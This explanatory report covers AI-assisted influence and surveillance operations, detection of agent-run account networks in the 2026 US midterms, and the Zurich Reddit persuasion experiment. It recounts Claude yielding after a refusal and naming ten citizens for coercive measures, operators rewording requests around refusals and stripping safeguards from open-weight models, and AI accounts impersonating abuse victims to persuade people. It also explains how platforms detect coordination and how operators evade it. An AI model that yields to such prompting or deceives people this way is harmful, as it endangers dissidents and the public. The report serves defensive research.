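OpenAI rated a Russian operation Category Five in October 2026, the highest rating it had given since it began publishing such cases. The rating reflects evidence that the operation had prompted politicians in several countries to comment publicly. The operation ran a front called the Social Research Center, whose employees in Latin America interviewed experts and wrote reports. The employees apparently did not know who they worked for, according to CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation*.

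NDTV's *OpenAI Says It Shut Down Russian, Iranian Propaganda Networks Using ChatGPT* (2026) reports that these employees wrote most of the centre's original material. The Bangladeshi operator, by contrast, had left the writing to the model. Here the operators used ChatGPT mainly to write internal reports, according to the passages of OpenAI's report in Il Tempo's *Intelligenza artificiale, allarme propaganda* (2026).

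OpenAI exposed an Iranian operation at the same time. Its operators used ChatGPT to polish articles and draft pitches from seven invented journalists. About a dozen small and medium-sized outlets published or syndicated almost 100 of the articles, which put the operation in Category Four. The operation also generated batches of social media comments, which attracted little engagement, according to Business Today's *OpenAI bans Russian and Iranian accounts over AI powered fake news campaigns*.

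In August 2026 OpenAI banned Russian accounts that promoted the International Burke Institute, a fake Israeli think-tank. OpenAI sampled 36 articles from the institute's website, and 34 were copies of real academics' work. Despite this impressive front, few people viewed the posts that ChatGPT wrote to advertise the site, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI bans Russian ChatGPT accounts posing as a fake Israeli think tank*. OpenAI placed the operation at the low end of Category Three.

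Operations that reach real media get high ratings partly by definition, since an operation reaches Category Four when mainstream media pick it up. Still, little of the success came from the number of posts. Almost 100 articles in real outlets were rated higher than 8,913 on invented ones.

### Watching people for the state

Operators divide monitoring tasks in much the same way. Officials or their contractors decide whom to watch, and the model sorts and summarises the incoming data or builds software to do so.

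Anthropic describes a Chinese contractor, probably working for government clients, who used Claude to produce briefings on public opinion. An automated pipeline took in 15 to 30 or more foreign news articles a day. Claude scored each article for political sensitivity, rewrote it in official terminology and formatted it as a government briefing. Some briefings recommended enforcement that only a state could carry out. An election office could use almost the same steps to find false claims about polling places, with different criteria for what to flag.

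A second Chinese case involved three users with apparent links to local police and state security. One ran a pipeline that gathered posts, queried a government database and sent daily reports to supervisors. Another used Claude to write a manual so that colleagues could copy the workflow. The third, a police academy student, asked for a weekly report on "stability maintenance", the official term for suppressing dissent. Claude first refused, but after further prompting it produced guidance that named ten private citizens as targets for measures such as coercive summonses and close monitoring.

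Anthropic's account is unclear about who selected those ten people. In one passage the student identified them, and in another Claude's output named them. The difference matters because Claude had a much larger role if it chose the people than if it only wrote up the student's list.

A consultant working with Mali's state intelligence service used Claude to build Lakana 360, a platform that monitors about 25 million SIM cards on the country's three mobile networks. Claude did engineering work and never processed the intelligence. The platform can write a dossier on any phone number, and at the consultant's request, the component that does this no longer requires a warrant. A model running on local machines writes the dossiers, so banning the consultant's Claude account stopped further development but left the platform running.

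Some claims about how much labour AI has saved need caution. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* repeats Anthropic's statement that a Chinese religious affairs unit shrank from many teams of analysts to one office that produces thousands of investigations a month. Anthropic's case study describes one operator running four streams of work, but does not explain how the company knows what staff the unit had before. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, told Axios that AI makes surveillance cheaper without fundamentally changing whom governments target, a more modest claim that is easier to believe.

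### The Chinese accounts in OpenAI's June report

OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two clusters of ChatGPT accounts that combined influence with some monitoring. The operators of the first, which OpenAI called "Data Center Bandwagon", probably belonged to a social media team at a private Chinese technology company with provincial government clients. They chose the topic and real news stories to go with it. ChatGPT wrote short comments and made images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and accounts posing as Americans posted them on X. ChatGPT also drafted the team's work reports and supplied code for managing its accounts.

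The operators of the second cluster, "Tech and Tariffs", asked ChatGPT for batches of short comments and cartoons attacking US trade and technology policy. They wanted the cartoons to show President Trump but not Xi Jinping. They also asked ChatGPT to propose a system that would scrape posts by "key persons", store and analyse them, and send out warnings. ChatGPT gave no ideas for collecting the data but wrote about 500 words of general advice on storing and managing it, so it refused the request at most in part.

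Li Ying, a Chinese dissident known as Teacher Li, was a target in both these cases and Anthropic's. The first cluster asked ChatGPT for comments insulting him, and the model refused to write personal attacks. Anthropic separately found that the Chinese users with links to local security bodies had used Claude to monitor his team's X account. There is no evidence that the same people did both. Each company saw only one kind of pressure on him, so the overlap is visible only from both reports.

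Neither cluster drew much genuine engagement, and OpenAI rates the activity Category One. OpenAI also connects "Tech and Tariffs" to a set of X accounts that falsely claimed their ChatGPT data had leaked. None of those accounts seems to have posted text from OpenAI's models. The connection depends on reposts and on accounts from both sets quoting the same post within a few hours, which is decent evidence but weaker than a prompt would be.

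OpenAI has an obvious interest here, since it needs data centres and was itself a target. It acknowledges that the operators exploited real public concerns about energy prices. Almost nobody read the campaign, so it is no reason to think American opposition to data centres comes from China.

### What the models refused

The reported refusals mostly involve requests that make the harm explicit. In the Central African case, Claude refused to name real people as militants to provoke action against them, and the operator attributed the claims to anonymous sources instead. Claude also declined to help with covert interrogation in a Chinese operation that tried to recruit informants on Uyghur fighters in Syria.

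Anthropic banned 16 accounts belonging to two Iranian units with ties to domestic security agencies. Claude had refused their explicit requests for profiling and propaganda, but Anthropic concedes that its safeguards let through many requests for surveillance tools. Those requests were probably harder to catch because a database or a browser extension looks much the same whoever uses it, whereas an insult or a false accusation is recognisably harmful in itself. One unit also analysed 155,216 tweets and picked out 39 opposition and diaspora accounts.

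Refusals affect the division of labour, because operators do the tasks that the model refuses. Several had to reword a request, tone it down or finish the job by hand, but they kept using the models until they were banned. The published cases probably understate how well refusals work, because an operator who gave up after the first one would leave little for a threat report to describe.

### What a developer can and cannot see

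A social media company usually first sees an influence operation when its posts are already circulating. An AI developer may see it earlier, while the operator is planning the campaign, choosing targets and drafting content. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2025) describes AI developers' vantage point as between the upstream companies that provide email or internet access and the downstream platforms that distribute content.

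An AI company can have strong evidence of an operation's intent. For example, a platform could have suspected that 300 accounts attacking the Muslim Brotherhood were working together, but Anthropic could read the master file behind them. The file set out a plan to dismantle the Brotherhood globally and named senior officials of the United Arab Emirates as the intended recipients of the work. The operation's own reports described the network's apparent independence as its "greatest strategic asset".

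Once an operation's content is published, Anthropic relies on public research and data from other companies to follow it. It can also depend on others for leads. Its Central African investigation began with a tip from the investigative project All Eyes on Wagner. OpenAI alerted it to activity in Kenya, where somebody had used Claude to write batches of exactly 50 tweets praising an energy minister, and had used the same template to advertise shops.

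Operators' internal reports are good evidence of what they intended but not of what they achieved, because contractors who want to be paid again have reason to exaggerate. According to CNA, the Russians behind the Social Research Center asked ChatGPT to find incidents they could take credit for without having been involved. Business Today adds that internal reports used misleading calculations to inflate the campaigns' effectiveness.

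Nobody can work out from the published cases how often a model chooses an account's actions, or what share of operations fail, because it also isn't known which cases each company left out. Anthropic says that it selected the most notable and novel activity it found, and that this is not typical misuse. Tom's Hardware counts more than 40 networks that OpenAI has disrupted since early 2024. Carelessness probably also makes some operators easier to identify. Three Iranian teams, for example, hid their location to get access to Claude but then repeatedly named their institutions in conversation with it.

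Both companies also benefit from looking vigilant. In Anthropic's favour, it publishes failures it could have kept quiet, such as a Chinese surveillance case in which Claude complied over many sessions and no safeguard intervened. It also releases lists of websites and accounts that outsiders can check, though they can't check the prompts that tie those accounts to an operator. Even access to the prompts wouldn't show whether these campaigns influence public opinion. DiResta (2026) treats that question as still open in *Production, Persuasion, and Power*.

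Bans can also make investigations harder. Klein told Axios that some operators moved to open-source models when Anthropic's safeguards and enforcement became too much trouble. When operators run a model on their own computers, no developer receives their prompts, so investigators can only examine their accounts and posts.

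## Agent-run account networks and the 2026 US midterms

On 18 September 2026 the New York Times reported that operators in Iran, China and Israel had run influence campaigns with agents built on open-weight models from Chinese companies. Hundreds of agents opened fake accounts on Instagram, Facebook, X and TikTok, filled them with political posts and coordinated their messages, according to the article (reprinted in ChinaTechNews' *Iran, China use AI to sway social apps*, 2026). US officials told the paper that this was one of the first times agents on Chinese models had handled every stage of a campaign. People who knew about the campaigns called them crude.

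If the report is right, these operators needed little human labour and may have left no prompts on a developer's servers. But much of the report is hard to check because it relies on officials and security researchers whom the Times does not name.

### What Meta's figures confirm

Three weeks earlier, Meta's *H2 2026 Adversarial Threat Report* (2026) had described some of the same activity. The table compares the main claims in the Times with what named people and companies have said.

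| Claim in the New York Times | Basis | What named sources add |
|---|---|---|
| Hundreds of agents opened and ran fake accounts | Unnamed officials and researchers | One Israeli firm confirms that agents ran about 1,000 accounts, but says it bought them |
| The Iranian and Chinese states backed two of the campaigns | Unnamed people with knowledge of them | Meta links a matching network to people in Iran and does not mention the state |
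| Nearly 80,000 people followed the Iranian accounts | No named source | Meta counts about 79,400 followers |
| Operators turned off the models' safeguards in most cases | Unnamed officials | No confirmation |
| Two Israeli companies ran campaigns | Unnamed people | One company admits running the accounts, and Meta describes a commercial network in Israel |

The Iranian network in Meta's report is almost certainly the one the Times described. In both reports, the personas claimed to live in large American cities, tagged journalists and politicians, and posted anti-Republican memes. Meta removed 4 Facebook and 31 Instagram accounts.

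Meta, however, says only that AI generated "some" of the content, and it does not mention agents or open-weight models in this case. Elsewhere in the report, Meta writes that it has not yet seen hostile groups use agents extensively at scale. US intelligence may know more than Meta does, especially about X and TikTok. The officials may also have described a fairly ordinary network as a new kind of threat. There is good public evidence that Iranian operators attracted an audience with memes, but only weak evidence that they used agents to do it.

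The Times also quoted Meta as saying that automated systems can now distribute content "with minimal human intervention", but left out the rest of the phrase, "per unit of output". The omission matters because one person can plan an entire campaign while software increases the number of posts. Meta's example was also an Israeli network, not the Iranian one.

The Iranian network's follower count also needs caution, because the followers had signed up for memes and the figure does not show how many of them were American or noticed the politics. A Meta spokesperson described the network's engagement as "meaningful but limited", according to Axios' *Meta disrupts Iran-linked AI operation targeting politicians, journalists* (2026). The operators also messaged prominent politicians and news outlets to propose collaborations, without success. Other networks in the same report had larger audiences.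 One, run from France and Spain, probably by freelancers working for Russians, had about 184,200 accounts following its Facebook pages and had spent around $21,400 on adverts.

There is almost nothing to assess about the Chinese campaign. A Turkish summary of the New York Times article, *NYT, İran, Çin ve İsrail'in yapay zekayla etki kampanyası yürüttüğünü iddia etti*, notes that the Times gave no details of the campaign's scope.

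### The "Mother-Child" network

The Israeli network in Meta's report shows more clearly how people and software divided the work. Operators set up pages and Instagram accounts that posed as local news outlets, religious organisations and activists in countries including France, Togo and Australia. Clusters of automated accounts then used AI to write comments that suited each post. The comments made the main accounts look busy, which was meant to get their posts in front of more real users. The operators called this arrangement "Mother-Child".

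Meta removed a network of 215 Facebook accounts and 1,044 Instagram accounts. About 248,000 accounts had followed the Instagram ones. Meta believes the network worked for several clients. Its work included criticising candidates before France's 2026 municipal elections, and a small cluster of bots also commented on the New York mayoral campaign.

The network sent its requests through an AI platform's API, an interface that lets one program use another over the internet, which suggests the model ran on somebody else's servers. The Times says the Israeli campaigns used open-weight models. The model could still have been open-weight, because companies also host such models for customers, but the hosting company could then have seen the requests. An open-weight model lets an operator avoid a developer's scrutiny only if the operator runs it privately.

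The Times of Israel's *Israeli firms among those experimenting with AI-powered social media bots* identifies this network as the second Israeli campaign described in the New York Times, and says the New York Times seemed to have no independent information about it.

### IntelEye's experiment

The evidence for the other Israeli campaign is better, because someone involved has spoken about it under his own name. IntelEye is a Tel Aviv company founded in 2023 by former employees of NSO Group, a spyware maker blacklisted by the US government. Its co-founder Maor Sellek told the New York Times that IntelEye "does not operate influence campaigns" and that it had used a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek for defensive research into how people could misuse models with weak safeguards.

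According to ynet's *צבאות הבוטים" של איראן וסין, החשש בארה"ב*, Sellek said the company bought about 10,000 accounts and had agents run about 1,000 of them. The model chose the topics and wrote the text without direct human involvement. The accounts joined discussions of Israel's October election, some supporting Prime Minister Benjamin Netanyahu and others opposing him. According to the Saudi newspaper Okaz, Sellek said the accounts had limited success in engaging users.

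Posting on both sides fits an experiment, since a political client would normally want to help one side, but it would also suit somebody who wanted to inflame the argument. Whatever the purpose, Israelis were arguing about an election with software and had no reason to recognise it as software. The company that claimed limited success had an interest in playing down the effect, although its claim is consistent with what happened to most of the operations in the AI developers' threat reports. A Meta spokesperson told the Times that this was probably a coordinated attempt to create inauthentic accounts across several platforms. Meta's automated systems had removed most of them. Sellek conceded that IntelEye should have told the platforms.

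Sellek's account also conflicts with the officials' on where the accounts came from. The officials said the agents created thousands of them, while Sellek said the company bought them. Platforms look for bursts of new registrations, and a buyer of older accounts can avoid that check. The supply of such accounts is large. Meta found about 575,000 mostly dormant accounts mass-produced in Pakistan, and it thinks they were being stored so that they would look established when used.

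### Detection without the prompts

An operator who runs a model privately can also remove the training that makes it refuse requests. Kyle Chan, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, told the Times that no company can shut such a system down. Platforms also lose a source of leads, because the model's developer can't see how it is being used. The operators of the International Burke Institute, the fake Israeli think-tank, used OpenAI's models, and Meta found the part of the operation on its own platforms after OpenAI shared information about it.

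Platforms still have information that AI developers lack, including when an account was registered, which device and internet address it uses, whom it follows and when it acts. Most of this doesn't depend on what the account writes, which is now the easiest thing to vary.

Text matching looks for accounts that repeat the same words, so it can miss accounts that make the same accusation in different words. For example, one account might post "The mayor sold our water", and another "Funny how the guy at city hall just happened to offload the reservoir". An agent can produce hundreds of such variations. Software that compares meanings could link the two posts, but it would also link them to posts by residents who are angry about the reservoir.

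Timing is harder to disguise. Suppose two unrelated accounts each post ten times a day at random moments. A post from the first has a window of two minutes, one on either side, in which a post from the second would count as a coincidence. A day has 1,440 minutes, so over a month of 300 posts:

expected coincidences = 300 × (10 × 2 ÷ 1,440) ≈ 4

If 100 of the two accounts' posts coincide in time, something probably connects the accounts, which might be an orchestrator or a televised debate that both owners were watching. Real people don't post at random times, so a detector has to compare the pair with other accounts that had the same reasons to post at that hour. An operator can add random delays to make detection harder, but a reply posted six hours after the news is less useful.

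Operators probably find it hardest to hide what their accounts promote, because promoting it is the point of the operation. The automated accounts in the Mother-Child network could word every comment differently, but they still had to comment on the same main accounts. Co-share similarity, a measure used in the ten-agent campaign study, detects a related pattern in what accounts re-share. An operator can weaken this signal by having each account spend most of its time on other subjects, but then needs more accounts to produce the same amount of promotion.

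Meta's cases contain several traces of this sort:

- A Russian network aimed at Hungary renamed its dormant pages at the same moment, just before its campaign began.
- A network run from Ukraine and Bulgaria used language models to write unique articles for its websites, yet some of its accounts posted identical messages in quick succession.
- The Iranian accounts connected only through proxy and hosting services in the US and Canada. This hid their location, but it is an odd habit for supposed students and graphic designers.

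Meta concludes that behavioural detection still works against operations that use AI, since this is how it identified the networks in the report. The conclusion has the same weakness as the discovery of fox8, because the report could not include networks that Meta's methods missed. A tip from OpenAI also led Meta to at least one of the networks. Few of these operators seem to have tried very hard to vary their behaviour, so the cases are little evidence of how well detection would work against a swarm designed to do so. Meta itself expects defenders to lose their current advantage eventually.

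### When real people look coordinated

A tenants' union might ask 200 members to post at 6 p.m. on the day before a council vote, and suggest some wording. If many members open accounts to take part, the result is a burst of similar posts from new accounts, all about one landlord. A detector could flag this as an influence operation.

A mistake would harm the union. If the platform suspends the accounts for a three-day review, the vote will be over before they are restored. If it labels them as suspected bots, the landlord can dismiss the tenants as fake. Schroeder and colleagues recognise that genuine grassroots activity often comes in bursts and is hard to distinguish from malicious coordination. They also warn that people may accuse real critics of being bots to discredit them.

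Even an accurate detector would make many such mistakes, because most accounts are genuine. Suppose a platform has a million active accounts, of which 1 per cent belong to covert networks. Its detector catches 90 per cent of these and wrongly flags only 2 per cent of the rest. The numbers are invented, but the arithmetic is general:

- covert accounts flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- genuine accounts flagged: 990,000 × 0.02 = 19,800

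More than two-thirds of the flagged accounts would belong to ordinary people. The platform could reduce these errors by requiring several signals at once, which would miss more networks, or by having a person check each case, which would be slower. Appeals help people who can safely prove who they are, but they are less useful to an activist hiding from a government, because the obvious way to win is to reveal their real name.

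### Fake accounts in the midterms

Some of the officials who spoke to the Times worried that operators would use similar methods on American voters before the midterm elections of 3 November 2026. The most detailed public figures come from Cyabra, a company that sells tools for detecting fake accounts and so has an interest in finding many. According to UA.News' *Fake bots targeted candidates in five U.S. states*, which summarises a New York Times report, Cyabra studied about 274,000 posts from 168,000 accounts on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X between 31 August and 19 October. The posts concerned six campaigns in Georgia, Kansas, Maine, Michigan and Ohio.

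Cyabra classified about 19,300 of the accounts, or 11.5 per cent, as fake or coordinated. About one post in nine showed signs of inauthentic activity. In Georgia, such accounts wrote a quarter of the replies to posts by the candidates for governor. They attacked candidates of both parties.

These are estimates from the company's own software, which weighs hundreds of possible signs of coordination, including creation dates, simultaneous posts and repeated talking points. The published totals don't include an error rate. If the software caught every fake account but wrongly flagged 5 per cent of genuine ones, about 7,800 of the 19,300 flagged accounts would belong to real people. Keith Noble, a vice president at Cyabra, says that genuine users may automate their accounts or post very often but don't hide who they are. That rule is reasonable for most people, but many genuine users have good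 reasons to stay anonymous.

Cyabra's example from Kansas is an account that did not exist before April and has published nearly 11,000 posts, at times up to 50 a day, often at exactly the same time. (These figures don't quite fit, because 11,000 posts by 19 October would average more than 50 a day.) Such an account is easy to catch and looks more like an old-fashioned bot than the adaptive personas that Schroeder and colleagues describe. Noble also says that real people run some of the fake profiles. We therefore can't infer the number of agents from the 19,300 accounts.

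Cyabra's most informative figure on reach is that genuine accounts drew 99.8 per cent of views on X. Fake accounts wrote about a ninth of the posts across all four platforms. If their share was similar on X, the average post from a fake account there got about one-sixtieth as many views as one from a genuine account. This may be partly because many of the fake accounts wrote replies, which fewer people see than the post above them. Those replies could still mislead a candidate or local reporter who reads them to gauge public opinion, and total views would not reveal this effect.

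Cyabra found no evidence that the accounts changed any votes, and it did not establish who ran them. It published its figures on election day, before anyone knew the results, and no assessment published since seems to have measured an effect. Even an accurate count of fake accounts is not enough to measure one, because that would require knowing which voters saw the posts and how their opinions changed compared with those of similar voters who did not see them.

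### Spamouflage returns

Before the midterms, X accounts belonging to Spamouflage, a long-running campaign with likely links to China, were again posing as American voters and questioning the integrity of elections. According to the Associated Press (2026), Graphika, a New York company that tracks online networks, found tactics much like those it had documented in 2024. One account appeared to replace another that had been taken down, and four accounts with a Spamouflage history were now amplifying personas presented as supporters of Donald Trump's MAGA movement.

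Another account, with more than 200,000 followers, presented itself as a blog about Philippine culture but now posted pro-China material and divisive content about the US. Graphika could not tell whether somebody had hijacked the account or its owner had sold it. Its followers probably came for Philippine culture, so its follower count is an even weaker measure of reach among American voters than the Iranian network's.

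Darren Linvill, who studies Spamouflage at Clemson University, told the Associated Press that there was "no chance it tips the balance in any real political conversation". He thinks the network is bad at imitating Americans but more effective at harassing members of the Chinese diaspora, which helps to silence them. An operation that fails to persuade voters can therefore still do serious harm to people whom a study of election posts would not include.

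Graphika's findings describe familiar tactics and do not establish that agents ran the accounts, so they do not confirm the Times's report of a Chinese campaign run by agents. So far, the public evidence from the midterms shows many fake accounts, which had a small audience on X and no known effect on votes, but it does not show whether agents made any difference.

### Making a swarm expensive

In their *Science* paper, Schroeder and colleagues propose several defences to make swarms more expensive to run and easier to discover, though they accept that none would stop every swarm. Meta's experience with Doppelganger, a Russian campaign it first reported in 2022, suggests that operators may persist even when most of their content is blocked. Meta says it usually blocks the campaign's adverts before anyone sees them, but the operators have kept coming back and have added smaller campaigns with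 different tactics.

The first proposal is continuous detection. Platforms would scan live traffic for accounts that act together too often to be independent, and outsiders would audit the results. Detection would be based on how accounts behave, not on whether their posts are true, so nobody would have to decide what counts as misinformation. Schroeder and colleagues doubt that platforms will do this well voluntarily, because fake accounts inflate the engagement figures that bring in revenue. But they worry that a government could use a legal mandate to punish platforms it dislikes. They suggest commercial pressure, such as removing platforms that don't comply from app stores or advertising markets. This would give a lot of power to the companies that run those markets, some of which own large platforms themselves.

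They also want users to have optional "AI shields", which would label posts that probably come from a swarm and let people hide them. A swarm could attack this system too, by reporting its opponents as fake and vouching for its own accounts.

### Proving that an account belongs to a person

Identity checks would make accounts harder to obtain in bulk. Schroeder and colleagues favour methods that allow "verified-yet-anonymous" posting. In one possible version, a trusted organisation confirms once that an applicant is a real person and issues a cryptographic credential. The platform can check that the credential is valid and hasn't already been used there, without learning the holder's name. Someone who wanted 10,000 accounts on one platform would then need credentials from 10,000 people.

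Schroeder and colleagues raise most of the objections themselves. Millions of people have no identity documents, biometric checks create privacy risks of their own, and criminals can hijack verified accounts. A policy that required real names would endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. The market that IntelEye used is another problem. If people can sell accounts, some will sell or rent their credentials, so the checks would raise the price of an account without ending the trade in accounts. The checks also would not stop the fake neighbours in Cyabra's study that were run by real people.

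These checks seem worth trying where they are optional, for instance as one of several signals a platform uses to rank replies. It is much harder to defend requiring people to pass them before they can speak at all.

### Sharing evidence and cutting the rewards

An "AI Influence Observatory" would be a network of universities, nonprofits and international bodies that pools evidence and publishes verified reports of incidents. It would help because, throughout this year's cases, each company sees only its own part of an operation. With data from X, TikTok and Meta, it might have been able to tell whether agents ran the Iranian network. But it would depend on companies sharing data about their users, and a government accused in one of its reports would question its independence.

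Schroeder and colleagues would also reduce the financial rewards for running swarms. Platforms would pay nothing for content that swarms spread, ignore fake engagement when ranking posts and sharing revenue, and publish audited figures on bot traffic. The change to ranking seems the most promising, because it would remove the reason for a Mother-Child network to exist. Withholding payments would deter people who make fake accounts for advertising income, but states don't need that income and firms for hire earn theirs from clients. The Israeli network had spent only about $100 on adverts, so very little of its business went through Meta.

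Schroeder and colleagues consider answering swarms with defensive agents that post clearly labelled corrections. They call this perhaps the most perilous of their countermeasures, since a government could use the same agents to drown out dissent. They would allow it only with independent oversight and public criteria for what counts as manipulation. They also doubt that well-meaning agents could out-argue malicious ones, because honest agents can't impersonate people and outrage tends to spread further than a careful correction.

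### What has been adopted

Companies have voluntarily adopted parts of this programme, and some did so before the paper appeared. Meta searches for coordinated behaviour and publishes technical indicators from its cases so other researchers can look for the same operators elsewhere. Before the midterms, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta opened centres where specialists watched around the clock for attempts to misuse the companies' tools, according to UA.News. Each company decides what to look for and what to publish.

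No regulator seems to have required the continuous, publicly audited detection that Schroeder and colleagues want, and the observatory remains a proposal. In the US, cooperation may have declined. *Officials see gaps in election communications as AI makes foreign influence easier* (DiMolfetta, 2026) cites sources who describe weakening ties between the federal government and its state and industry partners in the weeks before the vote.

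## The Reddit persuasion experiment and groups of agreeing agents

Counting fake accounts and how often their posts are viewed cannot show whether agents change anyone's mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich tried to find out by secretly having language models argue with people on Reddit. They reported that the models changed minds several times as often as human commenters did. That comparison is weak, and the team dropped the study after the forum's moderators made it public.

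Each person in the Zurich experiment argued with one account, whereas a swarm would present them with several accounts that agree with each other. Laboratory studies suggest that agreement among agents can make them more influential, especially on questions of fact. But the effects vary a good deal between studies, and researchers have measured them only within a single session.

### How the Zurich accounts worked

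The team used r/changemyview, a forum with almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. If a reply changes the poster's mind, the poster gives the person who wrote it a delta (∆).

*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the team's draft summary, describes how software chose the posts and wrote the replies:

1. A model with web search removed posts that needed knowledge of events after 2023.
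2. A program randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions.
3. In the personalised condition, a model read the poster's last 100 posts and comments and guessed their gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics.
4. Models drafted 16 possible replies.
5. Another model judged the drafts against one another in a knockout tournament.
6. A semi-automated account posted the winner after a random delay of at least ten minutes.

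A researcher also checked every comment for harmful content. The accounts posted 1,783 comments, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. They replied to 1,061 posts, but the team analysed only 478 of these because it excluded posts that had since been deleted.

| Source of the reply | What the models worked from | Replies that earned a delta | 95% interval |
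|---|---|---|---|
| Personalised | The post and a profile of its author | 18% | 13–25% |
| Generic | The post alone | 17% | 12–23% |
| Community aligned | The post, using a model trained on replies that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | – | 3% | 2–3% |

Profiling the posters made almost no difference. The model trained on successful replies did about half as well as the others. Imitating the forum's style may have hurt its results, but the choice of models could also explain the gap, because it was a version of GPT-4o, while the other two conditions drew on GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B.

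### Why the comparison with people is weak

The team randomly assigned posts to the three AI conditions, but human commenters chose which posts to answer and how much effort to make. The human average therefore covers one-liners from people who weren't trying very hard. To allow for this, the team also looked at expert users, who had earned at least 30 deltas before the comparison year and commented at least 30 times during it. The personalised AI replies did better than 98 per cent of these experts. The results also held when the team adjusted for how quickly each reply arrived. Effort and speed therefore probably don't explain the whole gap between the AI and human replies.

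The deleted posts are a bigger problem. The team discarded 55 per cent of the posts it had answered because they had been deleted, and posters who found the discussion annoying may have been more likely to delete their posts than those who had just awarded a delta. If none of the deleted posts had produced a delta, the success rate of the personalised replies would fall from 18 to about 8 per cent, assuming that deletions were spread evenly. That is still well above the human rate of 3 per cent, which could also fall if it leaves out deleted posts.

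The forum's moderators found that accounts had also lied about who they were, posing as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter (CMV Mod Team, 2025, *META*). A story from someone who seems to have lived through the issue can be persuasive, and an honest commenter cannot invent one. Some of the models' advantage may therefore come from lying rather than from arguing better, and the reported results do not separate the two.

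A delta also marks only modest persuasion, because posters have asked for counterarguments and can award a delta for reconsidering a view without abandoning it. It doesn't show whether posters still felt the same a week later, or whether the thread changed the views of people who read it without commenting.

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026) reports a fairer test. In four experiments, a program randomly assigned people to talk to an AI or a human persuader, without telling them which, and the AI was more persuasive than the experts. The human persuaders were at a disadvantage because they could not paste text or type while waiting for a reply. The result still makes it more likely that the Zurich team was right about the direction of the difference, though not necessarily about its size.

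### Consent and the reaction

The forum bans undisclosed AI content. The researchers did not ask its moderators for permission, and the moderators say they would have refused. The moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers wrote to them in March 2025, and told the forum's users in late April.

The researchers apologised for breaking the rules but argued that the subject was important enough to justify it, and that telling people about the AI would have made the study impossible. A University of Zurich ethics committee had approved the project, but the CMV Mod Team says the researchers later switched from the "values based arguments" in the approved plan to personalised ones without consulting the committee.

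The moderators replied that other methods were available. OpenAI, for example, had tested its models on a downloaded copy of the forum's discussions, without deceiving anyone. The researchers had a point, because they couldn't tell from an old discussion whether a living person would change their mind, and paid volunteers know they are in a study. But the experiments with human and AI persuaders show that researchers can get people's consent and still hide whether the persuader is a person or an AI. Using an unsuspecting forum made the study more realistic, but it exposed users to deception they hadn't agreed to.

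A researcher was supposed to review each comment, but the worst of them were still posted, including one in which the account described being sexually abused at 15. A reviewer who looks only for harmful advice or insults might well approve a sympathetic story that is entirely false.

The university gave the principal investigator a formal warning but, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025), stood by its approval of the study. It told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate. Logan MacGregor, one of the moderators, told The Washington Post (2025) that the experiment made him feel violated. Reddit issued "formal legal demands" against the researchers, according to an update to 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment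 on Reddit Users*. The team then gave up on publishing, so the findings come from a short draft written while the experiment was still running.

The draft also claims that users never raised concerns about AI, and presents this as a hint that networks of such accounts could blend into online communities. The silence is weak evidence, because people on the forum normally seem to hesitate to make such accusations. When the moderators revealed the experiment, they had to reassure users that discussing the fake accounts would not break the forum's Rule 3. Reddit had also removed some of the accounts for violating its terms before the moderators published their list of the 13 that were still active.

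### One agent or several

The Zurich team posted only the winning draft, so its results don't show whether three accounts would have done better than one. In *Multi-Agents are Social Groups*, Song, Tan and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of group size by having 93 people discuss self-driving cars and violent video games with one, three or five agents. The agents supported each participant's view on one topic and opposed it on the other. They used the same arguments in every condition, and participants knew they were talking to AI.

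Participants rated their opinions from 1 to 6 before and after the discussions. When the agents disagreed with them, people who faced three agents moved an average of 0.51 points towards the agents' view, while people who faced one moved an average of 0.16 points away. This 0.67-point difference is substantial for conversations that lasted about 24 minutes in total. But the number of agents made a clear difference only to opinions about video games, not to opinions about self-driving cars.

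Five agents shifted opinions less than three did, and not significantly more than one did. Song and colleagues suggest that people felt ganged up on and resisted, which psychologists call reactance. But they did not measure reactance, and with about 30 people in each group, the difference between three and five agents could also be due to chance.

### Taking agreement as evidence and wanting to fit in

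Psychologists distinguish two reasons why people follow a group. In informational influence, people take agreement as evidence that the group is right. In normative influence, they go along with the group to be accepted or to avoid standing out. Both can affect a person at the same time.

Taking agreement as evidence is reasonable when the sources are independent. Suppose an adviser is right 70 per cent of the time on yes-or-no questions, and both answers are equally likely beforehand. The adviser's answer then has odds of 7 to 3 of being right. If three independent advisers give the same answer, the odds multiply:

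(7 ÷ 3)³ ≈ 12.7 to 1, or about 93 per cent

If one operator writes all three answers, the extra two add no evidence, and the chance that the answer is right is still 70 per cent. A reader deceived by this synthetic consensus would think the answers were independent and put the chance at 93 per cent.

Song and colleagues found more evidence that participants wanted to fit in than of informational influence. Participants who talked to five agents felt more obliged to agree than those who talked to one, by 0.7 to 0.8 points on a seven-point scale. One participant described the agents as a high-school clique. But participants did not report significantly more informational influence as the number of agents rose.

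The experiment's design may have added to the pressure. A host agent pointed out when the other agents agreed, and two participants said this made them feel like outsiders. Participants in the five-agent group were also about seven years younger on average than those in the other groups, and within that group younger people tended to report more pressure. Even so, only 6 of the 30 people in this group said they felt pressure when asked directly, compared with 1 of the 31 who talked to a single agent.

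People relied on agreement much more in a study where answers could be right or wrong. In *More Isn't Always Better*, Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) asked 260 people to make 50 predictions each, such as whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. Participants answered, saw advice from one, three or five AI advisers, and answered again. The advisers were simple statistical models, each right 70 per cent of the time, and GPT-4o put their reasons into words. People rarely relied on the advisers more when there were more of them, but they did when the advisers agreed. The table shows the results for panels of three.

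| Prediction | Switched to the panel's answer: unanimous | Switched: split panel | Kept a correct answer when the panel was wrong: unanimous | Kept it: split panel |
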